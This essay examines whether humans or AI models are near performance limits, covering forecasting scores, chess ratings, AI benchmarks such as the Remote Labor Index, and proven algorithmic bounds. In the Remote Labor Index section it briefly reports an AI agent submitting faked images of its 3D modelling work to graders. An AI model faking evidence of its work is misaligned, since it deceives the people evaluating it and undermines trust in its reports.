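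In slides for the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divided the limits on human ability into three kinds. Chess players are limited by computation, writers by something intrinsic to writing, and medical researchers by what is known so far. More computation helps directly only with the first. A medical researcher who thought a million times faster would still have to wait for trial results.

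We can make the idea of irreducible error precise for forecasting. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the best possible estimate from the available information is p and the forecaster says f, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term can't be reduced, and only the second reflects the forecaster's mistakes. For events with p = 70%, someone who always says 80% gets an average score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect score is zero, but better judgement could lower this one by only 0.01.

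The limit changes when information improves, though. Suppose better polling splits those events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of happening and the other with a 45% chance. The irreducible part then falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. A forecaster could therefore be close to the limit for the information people now use but far from the limit for the information they could collect or notice.

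AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), whose authors include the writer Scott Alexander, accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to place the limit at human level. It compares putting the limit at today's best to timing the fastest human runner at 25 miles per hour and taking that for the speed of light. People differ greatly in skill, it argues, and the best person in a city usually surpasses the best in a village. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting. By 2010 it would have been the individual "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 teams of them.

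This history is good evidence against treating the current best as a limit. It is weaker evidence of how much improvement is left, because people can keep breaking records by smaller and smaller margins even when they are close to a limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not have much room left for improvement.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that forecasting requires fairly simple computation, so trained teams with simple tools can already learn almost everything that can be learned from the available data. They said they had never meant a limit set by human biology. In their view, better data and training can improve forecasts, and AI can help people make them.

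This clears up the original claim but makes a related one harder to test. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, objects that this is true almost by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement for the people using it. Correspondence chess players with engines presumably play at least as well as the engines alone, so by this comparison AI isn't superhuman at chess either. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

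It is more useful to ask whether a person still adds anything to the computer's play. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which people and computers play as teams, and argued for about two decades that these teams beat the best computers. According to the 2026 essay, the human partner had become useless by around 2013. The period in which people and machines do best together may therefore be temporary, although we can't infer from chess how long it would last elsewhere.

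The essay also disputes that AI pulls far ahead only where speed matters. Accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at around 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. One could object that both tasks, like chess, involve a great deal of search, but the protein example still shows that a long plateau in human results can be mistaken for a limit.

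The essay also claims that AI is already falsifying the predictions about forecasting and persuasion. On forecasting, it cites figures showing language models ahead of the median member of the public but about 20% behind superforecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027. Even at parity, AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. On persuasion, it cites debates in which a language model was usually more persuasive than people were, along with suicides and an assassination attempt linked to chatbots. The suicides and assassination attempt involve people acting against their own interests, but they don't show how AI compares with a skilled human persuader.

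Narayanan's position has become more conditional. The 2025 guide held that the framework would apply even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework applies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. Narayanan still doesn't expect any single laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work, and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI together.

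### Having a ceiling and being near it

The best-known proponents of the opposing view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI could far exceed human intelligence and that building such an AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that human abilities cover only a narrow range. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains his argument that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that had taken decades to reach the average person's level might therefore pass Einstein's almost immediately.

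Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress, found that chess programs took about 50 years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. They kept improving after that, and the line in Princeton CITP's graph stays straight as it passes the world champion's level. So human skill in a field can span a wide range that machines cross slowly, and there can still be a lot of room above the best person.

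Slate Star Codex suggests that human brains may play chess very inefficiently because they evolved for other purposes, much as a child who could only run Minecraft on a powerful computer would have to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. If so, we shouldn't expect even the best human players to be close to the limit at chess. This argument is weaker for persuasion, which people have practised on each other throughout their evolution.

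Both sides accept that some tasks have a limit on how well they can be done, but they disagree about how close people are to it. Arguments from chess often confuse whether a limit exists with how close people are to it. Tic-tac-toe has a limit, and ordinary adults have reached it. Chess almost certainly has one too, since the game is probably a draw.

Human players are far below the limit of chess skill. Although Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is closer to Stockfish's, around 3700, than to a beginner's, the Elo formula predicts that he would score only about one point in 100 games against Stockfish, probably from two draws. Games between people can make them seem closer to the limit, because title matches now have far fewer decisive games than in Steinitz's day.

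## How can one tell a true limit from a full scale outside games?

Engines showed how far human chess players are from the limit, but many other fields have no equivalent of an engine, so people have to judge from the scores themselves how much room is left. A score may have stopped rising for any of four reasons:

- The test has no higher mark to give.
- The remaining error is noise, which no amount of skill would remove.
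- A theorem forbids anything better.
- Better performance is possible, but the people or programs taking the test have stopped improving.

### A test with no higher mark

AI models often reach the top of a new test soon after it appears, while their effect on the economy grows more slowly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons. Test designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models specifically for the test.

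*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably a model answers easy questions, which such tests usually miss. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

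Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. They then tested 18 models and scored the same answers in several ways.

| What counts as success | Five best models |
|---|---|
| A right answer at least once in repeated tries | 100% |
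| A right answer on a single try | 96–98% |
| Right answers every time, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5–92.4%, averaging 85.8% |

The scale is full by the most lenient measure and nearly full by the usual one. The strict measure leaves more room because a model that gets each answer wrong with probability e gets k answers in a row right with probability only (1 − e)^k, assuming its mistakes are independent.

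| Right on a single try | Right 4 times in a row | Right 16 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 88.5% | 61% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 72% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 85% |

If models must give four right answers in a row to score, the gap between one with 97% accuracy and one with 98% grows from one point to almost four. If they must give sixteen, it grows to about 11. The models make no more mistakes than before, but each mistake lowers the score more, just as an unbalanced opening in chess makes each mistake matter more to the result.

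If a model failed the same 3% of families every time, it would score 97% by all three measures, and the stricter rule would make no difference. The five best models instead succeed at least once in every family but sometimes fail when asked again or asked slightly differently. They have the ability but don't use it consistently, which matters a great deal when a model has to do a task thousands of times unattended.

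A few faulty questions could also keep scores below 100%, but they can affect at most about ten of the 136 families, because the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right in 92.4% of them.

### A scale with room left

The same generation of models is far from the top of some other tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of real freelance projects in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in July 2026 that the test has 240 projects, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent's score is the share of projects in which its work was at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

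| When | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure also appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and the latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In Anthropic's comparison, two other leading models score about 21%, so the index still clearly separates the best models.

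The rise is partly due to changes in how the models were tested. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client, opened the finished files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back if it found problems. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Even if it had failed the other 22, its score would still have been 14.6%.

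This scale will fill up too. It has no mark for work better than the professional's, so an agent that always matched the professional and one that was far better would both score 100%. Scores might also level off below 100%, since reasonable clients can disagree about which of two good designs is better.

The limit can also come from the judge. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI judges that it had calibrated on older models. According to 新智元, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its work, and a judge had to open the 3D model to find out. With AI judges like these, an agent could approach full marks while still doing poor work. Regan's estimates of perfect chess had a similar weakness, because they depended on the engine used as the judge.

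Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the grading criteria. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong then tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

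### When the remaining error is noise

Suppose someone forecasts the tosses of a fair coin, and we grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 on every toss. A 60% forecast for heads scores 0.16 when the coin lands heads and 0.36 when it lands tails, for an average of 0.26. A 100% forecast for heads averages 0.5.

Without inside information about the toss, nobody can expect to do better than 0.25, so a forecaster who levels off there has reached the limit.

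Luck makes it hard to tell who is at the limit. The forecaster who says 60% scores 0.01 worse on average, but the difference on a single toss is either 0.09 in their favour or 0.11 against. It takes nearly 400 tosses for the average difference to reach about two standard errors. For a forecaster who says 55%, it takes more than 1,500. Halving a forecaster's error quadruples the number of events needed to detect it. Testers similarly need ever longer matches to tell two strong engines apart.

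We don't know the true probability of an election result or a war, as we do with a coin flip, so we can't subtract the noise from a forecaster's score. This makes it hard to interpret comparisons of AI with people. An estimate in the previous section put language models about 20% behind superforecasters. If that refers to Brier scores, the models' distance from the limit depends on how much of the score is noise. The next table uses invented scores of 0.120 for superforecasters and 0.144 for a model.

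| Part of the score that is noise | Superforecasters' avoidable error | Model's avoidable error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 1.2 |
| 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.084 | 1.4 |
| 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.044 | 2.2 |
| 0.115 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 5.8 |

The same 20% gap could mean that the model is almost as good as the superforecasters or that it makes nearly six times as much avoidable error. Noise hides differences in skill in forecasting, as draws do in chess. Even a tie with superforecasters would not show that either side had reached the limit.

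Disagreements between forecasters give some information about the limit. If two forecasters say f and g, and a third simply averages them, then whatever happens,

score of the average = average of the two scores − (f − g)²/4.

Suppose a model and a team of superforecasters have equal Brier scores over many events but differ by 20 percentage points on each. Averaging their forecasts would improve the score by 0.2²/4 = 0.01, so each was at least 0.01 worse than the best score possible with their combined information. If their forecasts agree, we learn little, because both could be making the same mistakes.

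Whether randomness sets a true limit depends on where it comes from. No forecaster can remove the randomness in a coin toss. A model that counts the steaming mugs in a picture correctly on nine tries out of ten also makes unpredictable errors, but a more reliable model could avoid them because the right answer is in the picture.

For persuasion, we don't even have a formula that separates noise from avoidable error. People sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to an argument, and some won't change their minds whatever anyone says. In the debates in the previous section, a language model was usually more persuasive than its human opponents, so those people were not at the limit for that kind of debate. But we can't tell from their losses how close the model was to it.

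### When a theorem forbids better

A mathematical proof can give much firmer evidence of a limit. The discrete Fourier transform takes N measurements of a signal, such as a sound, and calculates the strength of each of N frequencies. Since every frequency depends on every measurement, the direct method takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, reuses intermediate results and needs only about N log N.

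For six decades, nobody found a method for computing the Fourier transform that improved on N log N by more than a constant factor. As Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform*, N log N seemed as good as possible, which it provably is for sorting. A list of n items can be in n! orders, and a comparison of two items has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. To identify the right one, k must be at least log₂(n!), which is roughly n log n. This limit applies to every method that sorts by comparing items, including those not yet invented.

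The Fourier transform had no such proof without extra conditions. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that it needs about N log N operations if the calculation never multiplies by a number larger than one in absolute value. Later proofs relied on other restrictions.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI. One was a way to compute the Fourier transform in fewer than N log N steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that this barrier had stood since the 1960s. The number of steps in the new method grows like N(log N)^(1 − ε), where Cook gives ε as 10^−13. For a million measurements, this would save less than a hundred-thousandth of one operation, ignoring constant factors. The saving has no practical value, but the result proved that N log N was not a true limit.

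The same release broke the n log n barrier for multiplying n-digit numbers. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), the mathematician David Harvey recalled that people had widely believed the old bound to be optimal.

In November, OpenAI's AI found how far the number of steps needed to compute the Fourier transform can be reduced. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result applies to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available. Any such circuit needs at least a constant times N√(log N) steps. For any positive ε, there are circuits that use N(log N)^(½ + ε) steps, nearly matching this bound. The proof checker Lean has verified both bounds.

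| Method or limit | Growth in steps | Steps for a million measurements, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | N² | 1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform, 1965 | N log N | 20 million |
| OpenAI's method, October 2026 | N(log N)^(1 − ε), with ε = 10^−13 | 20 million |
| Limit proved in November 2026 | N√(log N) | 4.5 million |

To prove the lower limit, OpenAI's AI had to rule out every circuit with fewer steps. It showed that any small circuit for the Fourier transform would let someone split the table of numbers describing the transform into two simple parts, one made of combinations of a few basic patterns and the other mostly zeros. The table can't be split this way, so the circuit needs at least about N√(log N) steps.

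The theorem's limit doesn't include the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which is most of the running time in real programs, and it doesn't apply to methods that use operations other than weighted sums. Maier expects little practical change, since even a perfect implementation would save at most a factor of four or five for a million measurements.

Experts made the opposite mistake about multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables grows like n^ω, with ω = 3 for the standard school method. Many hoped to lower ω to 2, which would make multiplying two tables almost as fast as writing them down, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

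In October, OpenAI's AI lowered the best known value of ω from about 2.37 to 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can go lower. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues saying over the decades that they were extremely confident ω was 2. So before there was a proof, experts expected too much improvement in this problem and too little in the other.

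### How to recognise a stall

The N log N barrier, which looked like a mathematical limit between 1965 and 2026, was a stall, meaning that better methods existed but nobody had found them. The main clue was that every proof of the limit depended on restrictions that might not apply to a new method. The long plateau in predicting protein shapes, which ended with AlphaFold, was also a stall.

These cases are easy to classify now because someone eventually did better. To identify a stall while it is happening, we need evidence that the test has room for higher scores and that a higher score is achievable. The best evidence is a person or program that already does better on the same test under the same conditions. We would also want scores to have stayed flat over several generations of models, despite more computing power, more data and different training methods.

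Visual perception would be a good place to look for a stall. Errors in perception account for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and longer reasoning helps models far less with images than with text. Most people can answer these questions, so neither noise nor a theorem rules out higher scores. But the exam dates from November 2026, and longer reasoning is only one way to improve a model. If several more generations of models kept missing the same kinds of visual questions, a stall would become the most likely explanation.

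A short flat stretch is weak evidence of a lasting plateau. On the Remote Labor Index, the record first rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%, or from six projects to ten, but the next update brought it to 16.1%.

### Using the checks from games

Chess engine testers make results informative again by starting games from harder positions. Test designers can do the same by choosing questions that models sometimes get wrong. This worked for Kelly and colleagues, but their filter let through many questions that a model would usually answer correctly. If each of their five models had a 3% chance of error on a question and tried it four times, there would be a 46% chance of at least one wrong answer among the 20.

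Choosing questions this way can also make a comparison unfair, because a question that one company's model failed may suit another company's model better. Chess engines can swap sides to cancel an unfair opening, but an exam for AI models has no equivalent. Harder questions can also test a different skill. Adding university physics to the exam would lower the scores without measuring how reliably a model counts mugs.

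A handicap can show differences between systems that all get full marks. A tester could give the AI less time, less information or a smaller budget than the human professional, or make it argue for the less popular side in a debate. The handicap at which the two do equally well measures the gap between them. But nobody knows how many hours of lost time are equivalent to a missing document. A handicap may also reward skills other than the one being tested, as Leela's queen-odds games did. Even a well-chosen handicap compares the AI with particular people and doesn't show how much better anyone could do.

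The idea behind time odds, comparing how much computation is needed for equal results, remains useful when models reach the maximum score. If two models both answer every question correctly but one uses a tenth of the computation, it has improved in a way the scores don't measure. Prices are a poor substitute for measuring computation, because a company can change them without changing the model.

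The method fails if extra computation can't close the gap. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index projects. It would need about eight attempts per project to reach Fable 5.2's 41.3% if each attempt had the same independent chance of success and someone always recognised good work. In practice, GPT-5.5 would probably fail many of the same projects every time, and the AI judges' poor results show that it is hard to identify the good attempts automatically.

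Exact answers give the strongest check, as tablebases do in chess endings. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof whether a person or a machine wrote it. Most freelance projects and political forecasts have no such check, and performance on tasks that have one may be a poor guide to performance on the rest. Even in mathematics, an exact answer settles only the question that was asked. Lean can confirm that the Fourier theorem follows from its definitions, but not that counting weighted sums is a good way to measure the resources a program uses on a real computer.
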